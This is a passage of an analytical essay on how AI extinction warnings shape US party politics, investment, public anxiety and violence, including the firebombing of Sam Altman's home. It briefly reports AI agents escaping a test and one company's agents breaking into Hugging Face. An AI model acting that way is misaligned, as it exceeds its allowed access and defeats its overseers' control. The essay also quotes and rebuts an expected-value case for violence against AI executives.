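Conservatives' concern hardly changed. It should have fallen if they had been following Trump in dismissing the danger, but it might have risen as much as liberals' concern did if a Republican president had not been promoting AI.

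The parties also disagreed about how serious AI's risks are. In YouGov's September poll, only 29% of Republicans called them very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats. But the question covered AI's risks in general, and a Republican who worries about extinction may worry less about jobs or bias. In Roniger's earlier experiment, Republicans saw more existential risk than others did.

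*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, published in March 2026, seems to contradict these polls by describing AI as not yet strongly polarising. The researchers registered their plans in advance and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, when party leaders had not taken strong positions on AI. The study is therefore better evidence about party division at that time than about party division now.

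Of the political stories the researchers tested, a pessimistic one raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each story had a larger effect on people who started out with the opposite view of the technology, so optimists and pessimists moved closer together.

This suggests that people can still change their minds about AI when they hear an argument. But the stories came from a fictitious politician, and the experiment did not indicate which side the politician was on. Real voters usually know this about a speaker, and it is what makes issues partisan.

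### The president's answer

Trump gave voters a clear cue in six social media posts on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development. Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would destroy the world was "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia or the "Global Warming Scam". RTL Today's *I am the hoax buster* (2026) reports that he also called opponents of AI and data centres "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

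Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The same day, he called Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, during a live interview and told thousands of technology executives and investors over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reports that a week later he was still mocking the warnings and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence".

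Trump's one argument that deserves an answer is that a slowdown could make the United States lose its lead over China. Advocates reply that they want an agreement that binds China too. That is reasonable, but it makes their plan depend on a government that American voters cannot influence.

He also asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His adviser David Sacks and Sacks's co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested instead that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and with competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. If so, the companies would benefit from frightening people. The two explanations conflict, because the same rules could hardly both bankrupt the companies and protect them from their competitors, but a voter who only wants to know which side to take doesn't need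 them to agree.

### Attacks on the messengers

Many of the attacks that month were on the people giving the warning. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism was an easy target for Trump's supporters because its best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, is in prison for fraud.

Others criticised METR, the research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to proposals for putting outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, says that some AI safety experts used to work on countering disinformation, and that one of them wanted special restrictions on Trump's speech. It also complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders.

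If a law gives evaluators power over companies, it's fair to ask who chooses them. A profession drawn mostly from one political side will have trouble winning the other side's trust, even though an evaluator's opinion on immigration doesn't affect whether an AI model can hack a bank.

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind the attacks. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for tighter oversight of AI companies, so he is on the advocates' side. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine existed before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and spiked immediately afterwards.

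Johnston concludes that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups produced and amplified much of the backlash. He names the campaign groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work. He also found that people with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype.

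His analysis is good evidence that people with money at stake took part. It's weaker evidence about their share of the sceptical posts, because he searched for particular attacks and then studied the accounts that made them. He would have needed a random sample of sceptical posts to know how many came from ordinary people who disagreed with Coxon. The spike doesn't prove coordination either, since thousands of people often react to the same news on the same day.

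Model Republic, which published Johnston's analysis, found firmer evidence in November by tracing the shortened links that influencers used to share certain articles. The links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm that pays creators for clicks. Model Republic found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on selling chips to China, and only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI. One post was openly labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry was not united, however, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had meanwhile called for slower development.

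Advocates spend money on persuasion too. 虎嗅网 reports that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into advertisements in important states, including one in which a mother talks about her child's suicide, while more than $140 million in political money backed Build American AI. The $8 million paid for a single campaign and the $140 million is a much broader total, so the figures don't directly compare the two sides' spending.

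### The claim that advocates planned it

Opponents say the September alarm was itself a planned operation. Three days after Coxon's thread, Thorne (2026) asked in *The Birth of a Panic*, published on a conservative website, whether somebody had orchestrated the alarm. She thought it suspicious that activist groups and new laws are already ready when such alarms begin.

On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test. The disclosure appears to have prompted two AI bills in the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced one two days later, and Lieu's press release cited the escape.

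These dates come from *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), the fullest version of the accusation. Wang, who writes for a conservative student paper at Stanford, argues that a network of effective altruists exploited the escape, the July appeal by AI company employees and Coxon's resignation to build support for a slowdown. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the appeal. Amodei had hired Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, at OpenAI in 2017. Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, and later became a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund.

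Some of Wang's links are real but prove little. Hedley joined Longview in 2024, after the fund had collapsed in 2022. Wang also notes that Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, but that institute promotes technological progress and is an unlikely place to recruit people for a slowdown. Hedley's history shows that a committed campaigner helped to organise the appeal, but not that some 1,300 employees signed it for any reason other than agreeing with it.

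The accusation about Coxon is more specific. Goertzel writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. The college has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though Goertzel concedes that the exact amount is "online gossip". If this is right, Coxon was interested in the danger before he worked on the technology, and news reports that presented him as a programmer frightened by his own work left out something relevant. He could still have learned something on the job that made him leave.

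The news outlet Pirate Wires then reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent advocates, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with outside organisations. The outlet's summary, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, also cites a source who said DEY. had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

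It would be unremarkable if a firm started handling Coxon's calls after his thread had spread, but if the firm knew about the thread beforehand and prepared other guests, the publicity was partly planned. The evidence for advance planning is one anonymous source, and Soares had another reason to give interviews that month, because the British paperback of his book was coming out.

Companies, charities and governments all use publicists. But if Coxon had professional help when he denied working with anyone, the denial did more damage than the help, because opponents could truthfully say he had concealed it. Advocates could have avoided this by naming the firm at the start.

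### Keeping Republicans involved

Advocates have tried hard to keep the warning from becoming partisan. For example, they have sought endorsements from both left and right and sent Soares on Steve Bannon's *War Room*. An appearance with Bannon will annoy some liberals, but it reaches people who would ignore the same argument from Sanders.

Hawley's investigation into the attack on Hugging Face is probably more useful than an endorsement. A Republican senator does not have to accept any forecast of extinction or directly contradict the president to ask why one company's AI agents broke into another company. Lieu introduced his bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Neither effort had produced a law by early December, and in September RTL Today described Congress as apparently deadlocked.

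Anthropic's money has also reached both parties. According to Wang, the company is the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign and the second largest to Lieu's. American companies can't legally give directly to candidates for Congress, so such totals normally combine gifts from employees and from a company's political committee. Even so, an opponent can now say that Anthropic bought a bipartisan bill from both sides.

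Republican and Democratic voters differ less on specific AI rules than on how much they fear AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards and 91% thought it important to establish guardrails for AI. If Republicans are 30% of adults, more than half of them supported the standards even if everyone who didn't was a Republican. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups also grudgingly accepted testing and a kill switch. An advocate for those measures can probably work with both parties even while the parties argue about extinction.

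### Whether the split would have come anyway

Publicity probably started the fight sooner and made it more personal, but a serious attempt to restrict AI would have started one anyway. Basu says Trump wanted faster AI development from the beginning, and his administration had long opposed regulation. The influencer campaigns that Model Republic traced had been running for more than a year by November 2026. A company that stands to lose its most valuable product has good reason to fight a ban, even one that gets no publicity.

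A split between Democrats and Republicans was less inevitable. Conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals in 2023, and Bannon's dislike of technology companies is at least as strong as Sanders's. Trump's alliance with those companies may have done more to divide voters by party than anything the advocates said. Liberals who had never heard of Yudkowsky still had reasons to distrust a technology Trump was promoting.

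Britain is a rough comparison, because ControlAI relied mainly on private meetings there. It found allies in both the Conservative and Labour parties, so this approach seems to have worked across party lines. But it didn't persuade the government, and party loyalty may matter less when nobody expects a bill to pass.

YouGov's comparison has no data between 2023 and September 2026, so it can't show whether the gap between Democrats and Republicans opened after Trump's posts on 14 September or had been growing for years. A pollster could have measured the effect of publicity in the United States by asking Democrats and Republicans the same question every week from August to October. If Republican concern had risen after Coxon's thread on 8 September and fallen after Trump's posts, the president's cue would be the most likely cause of the fall.

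## Warnings that lead listeners to build AI, despair or turn violent

Party loyalty gives some people a reason to reject the warning. But listeners who fully accept it may respond in ways the advocate didn't want, by founding an AI company, giving up on the future or attacking somebody.

### The investors who listened

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that true information can do harm. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his definitions, describes one of them, the *attention hazard*, as the risk that comes from merely drawing attention to potent ideas or data, even ones people already know about. For instance, a terrorist may have read about a hundred diseases without knowing which one experts fear most.

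Listeners who are warned that AI could defeat humanity also learn how powerful it would be, which is how the friend in Karnofsky's example came to want the right people to build it first. Something like this has already happened. Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That summer Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised the book on his blog the following February. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

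In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted, he credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind to get funded and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a man who had been attacking his company, so the words "than anyone else" deserve some scepticism. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for this, so he wasn't admitting harm. Yudkowsky, however, regards OpenAI's launch as a disaster.

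The book's influence is less certain than the sequence of events makes it seem. Musk had invested in DeepMind before *Superintelligence* came out, and said he did so to keep an eye on the technology. The book may have strengthened a fear he already had. His worry about Google also came partly from its size and from his arguments with its co-founder Larry Page, who was much more relaxed about machines replacing people.

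### Whether the companies would have come anyway

Companies would still have built powerful AI if nobody had warned of superintelligence. The research and hiring that led to today's AI did not depend on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Hinton and two of his students showed in 2012 how well deep learning could recognise images, and large technology companies soon started hiring the field's researchers. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

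The warnings could still have changed when the race began. Google had capable chatbots before ChatGPT but was slow to release them, and it hurried once OpenAI had shown how many people wanted one. Without OpenAI, the race might have begun a few years later, giving safety researchers more time to work. But the people running the leading companies might then have been executives who had never thought about extinction. Nobody can measure whether that would have been worse, but it depends on how much safer the worried founders have made AI. An advocate who thinks the founders' safety work is mostly for show should count the early publicity as a serious mistake, while one who thinks their caution has mattered could reasonably consider it worth the lost time.

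The risk that a warning will encourage AI development is smaller now. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky wrote that Nvidia was worth $4.5 trillion because companies wanted more AI chips than it could make. Few investors still need a talk show to tell them that AI is valuable. Popular books in 2026 also mostly reach people who couldn't build a frontier model, whereas in 2010 a private introduction could make a real difference to a small company that few investors took seriously.

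Bostrom's definition covers ideas that people already know, though, so common knowledge doesn't fully remove the hazard. A defence minister may know that AI is important and still not have considered a national project to build superintelligence. Karnofsky's worry about officials who hear only "powerful" applies to this minister. Advocates can lower the risk by explaining, as part of the warning, why building an uncontrollable system first would not give a country control of it. They should also avoid pointing out which research directions look most promising.

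### Anxiety and giving up

Psychiatrists have started to describe fear of AI as a clinical matter. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review from 2026, sorts it into five categories, including existential and catastrophic anxiety about the future. According to the review, media stories and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen such fears in people who have had no alarming experience with AI, and people who cope badly with uncertainty may be especially prone to them. This is a plausible account of how a warning could hurt somebody, but it doesn't show how many people have been hurt.

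Surveys of AI anxiety tend to measure something broader than fear of extinction. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports a January 2025 survey of 3,270 German adults about fears arising from AI-related changes in their own lives. The average score was 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, somewhat below the midpoint of 84. Retired people were among the most anxious, so fear for one's own job can't fully explain the anxiety. But a high score might reflect confusion about new gadgets as easily as dread of extinction.

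Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) came closer to the subject in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, which used an online questionnaire for the public in Saudi Arabia. They questioned people only once, so they could measure how anxious the respondents were but not whether a warning had caused their anxiety. To find that out, researchers would need to show a warning to a random half of a group and compare both halves some weeks later, preferably asking about sleep and concentration as well as opinions. The experiments on messages measured beliefs and support for policies instead.

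Evidence that people have rearranged their lives is mostly anecdotal. Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. The same summer Forbes interviewed Alice Blair, who had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology partly because she feared that AI would kill her before she could graduate. Such stories show that a few people take the warning very literally, but not how common this is, since reporters look for the most striking cases. Soares is also the person giving the warning, so he is a poor guide to how his audience reacts. Good survey evidence on how many people have changed plans for study, savings or children because of extinction is hard to find. The Rethink Priorities poll of 2023, in which most Americans worried little about AI in daily life, suggests that deep distress was rare then, though it may be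 less rare after September 2026.

Despair can also discourage political action. The writer JA Westenberg, quoted on the blog avdi.codes, calls doomerism "a form of political paralysis" and argues that people who think the future is already settled don't vote or organise. One would expect this response from listeners who hear of a threat but no workable remedy. But fear can also lead people to act. Blair ended her studies because of it, and went to work for the Center for AI Safety to try to prevent the disaster.

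Distress alone isn't a good reason to stay silent. A doctor who finds a tumour should tell the patient, even though the news is upsetting, because the patient may be able to do something about it. But the doctor shouldn't describe a 10% risk of death as a death sentence. Similarly, an advocate who puts the risk from AI at 10% should mention that survival is much more likely, particularly when speaking to teenagers, who are choosing what to study and can't yet vote.

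### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards.

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes the federal charges against Moreno-Gama. Prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman, threw the firebomb, then struck the glass doors of the headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers say they found kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI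 executives and investors and listed names and addresses. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the federal explosives charge and up to 10 on the federal firearm charge. California has separately charged him with attempted murder.

The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). In May, his lawyer was reported as saying that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI and was having a mental health crisis (Newsday, 2026). By July the defence was saying he had acute psychosis, and a judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Police were also trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout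 (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

If the document is Moreno-Gama's, fear of extinction was at least part of his motive, since the document refers to humanity's "impending extinction". He had also written online that "it's time to actually act", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. But other influences had nothing to do with AI safety. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) cites reports that he took inspiration from Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, and had talked on a podcast about "Luigi'ing" company heads. If he was psychotic, as the defence says, he could have fixed on any frightening idea he came across. The public record doesn't show that any particular book or interview led to the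 attack.

Two days later, police arrested two people over gunfire near Altman's house. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had targeted him, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the incident was unrelated to Altman, so it shouldn't count as violence over AI.

### Who got the blame

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) also quotes San Francisco's district attorney, who blamed "incendiary rhetoric" about AI more generally. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) argues that the apocalyptic framing of safety concerns may itself have become dangerous.

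Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that he and other heads of AI companies had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms, and that his post calling for calm used some of the same language. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, seemed to accept part of this criticism. Within a week he was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric, as Angelo (2026) reported for Fortune.

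Advocates condemned the attack at once. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Pause AI and Stop AI both said the suspect had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). He had, however, spent about two years on Pause AI's public chat server, where he posted 34 messages. According to Pause AI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

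Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, described a generational divide, with younger social media users applauding the attack. Many people who applaud attacks on executives have probably never heard of alignment. Violence over AI also has other causes. Days before the firebombing, somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and he found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers". Lubrano places both attacks in a decades-old pattern of violence against technology, but adds that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of such attacks. Without one, nobody can tell whether warnings of extinction have made them more frequent.

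### Whether extreme stakes justify extreme acts

Critics fear that a listener could reason their way to violence. There are about 8 billion people, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. A listener might conclude from this that killing one executive was justified if it lowered the risk by even that much.

The conclusion is flawed because large stakes multiply the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit of being right. By the same calculation, a murder that *raised* the risk by one in a million would cause 8,000 expected deaths on top of the victim's. Nobody can predict the effect of an assassination on AI development that precisely, or even say with confidence whether it would raise or lower the risk.

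Yudkowsky thinks an attack couldn't prevent extinction. He writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if Google closed its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. He thinks only a worldwide ban would work. He compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which fails however desperate the parent is. A commenter objected that the comparison misses how an attacker thinks, since puppies don't cause cancer but Sam Altman does help drive the AI race.

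The objection is harder for more moderate advocates to answer. Yudkowsky can dismiss a short delay because he expects everyone to die after it. Advocates who want a slowdown so that researchers can finish their work believe that extra time is valuable, so they can't call a delay useless. They have to argue that violence would backfire. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists ways it might: journalists would cover the crime instead of the technical dispute, the victims would become martyrs, and the conflict would bring secretive and confrontational leaders to power. *You can't trust violence*, by another advocate, adds that governments could cite the violence to justify a crackdown on dissent.

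These predictions are sensible, but the experimental evidence is weaker than advocates sometimes imply. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read about protests. Nonviolent protest clearly increased support for the cause, while violent protest reduced it very slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Historical research on nonviolent movements mostly concerns independence and regime change, as *You can't trust violence* concedes, rather than laws about a technology. In the experiments on radical flanks, destroying property helped the moderate groups.

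The case against violence therefore has to rest largely on morality, and it can. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He explains that advocates talk so much about effectiveness because almost everybody already agrees that violence is immoral. Critics then taunt them as cowards who would be bombing data centres if they truly believed the warning. These critics would call advocates dangerous for supporting violence and insincere for opposing it, so no answer could satisfy them.

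Yudkowsky's support for air strikes on rogue data centres makes him easier to criticise. He answers that lawful force, at least in a well-run state, comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn and obey. A government can avoid an air strike by not building the data centre, but an executive can't know what would satisfy a stranger with a petrol bomb. This difference is real but depends on the state being well run, and another commenter pointed out that governments can be capricious too.

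### What speakers can do

Advocates aren't responsible for everything listeners do in response to a true statement. If the possibility of a violent listener were enough to forbid a warning, nobody could report a dangerous factory or a corrupt official. But advocates can foresee that some people in a very large audience will be unstable, and can choose their words accordingly.

Mowshowitz wants speakers to stop calling people who build AI "murderers" or "evil", even if the speaker thinks the word is accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves. He doesn't object to speakers saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, provided they believe it, because that is a claim about cause and effect. Calling the builders mass murderers directs listeners' anger at particular people. It is also misleading on Yudkowsky's own account, because someone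 else would take over the work of any one of them. Journalists have a similar duty, and Mowshowitz was appalled that the San Francisco Standard printed Altman's address and a picture of his house in an article about the attacks.

Admitting uncertainty also helps, because a listener who hears that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and that serious people disagree has more reason to wait and argue than one who hears that death is certain. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of catastrophe, so they can't honestly offer that reassurance. That gives them more reason to repeat that violence is wrong and to describe a lawful alternative.

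Pause AI argues that frightened people look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements some of them would act alone. A speaker should therefore end a warning with a specific action, such as supporting a bill or calling a representative. This probably helps many people, but it can't reach everyone. Moreno-Gama had two years of access to a community that offered petitions and legal protests. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, wants advocates to treat preventing radicalisation as ongoing work.

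Part of that work is noticing trouble among allies. Stop AI had a policy of nonviolence from its beginning, but its former leader, Sam Kirchner, disappeared in November 2025. Callers had warned police that he was threatening to buy weapons and kill OpenAI employees, according to RealClearMarkets, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. *You can't trust violence* was written by an advocate who agreed with Stop AI that the AI companies were endangering everyone, and who phoned the companies' security teams to warn them about Kirchner.
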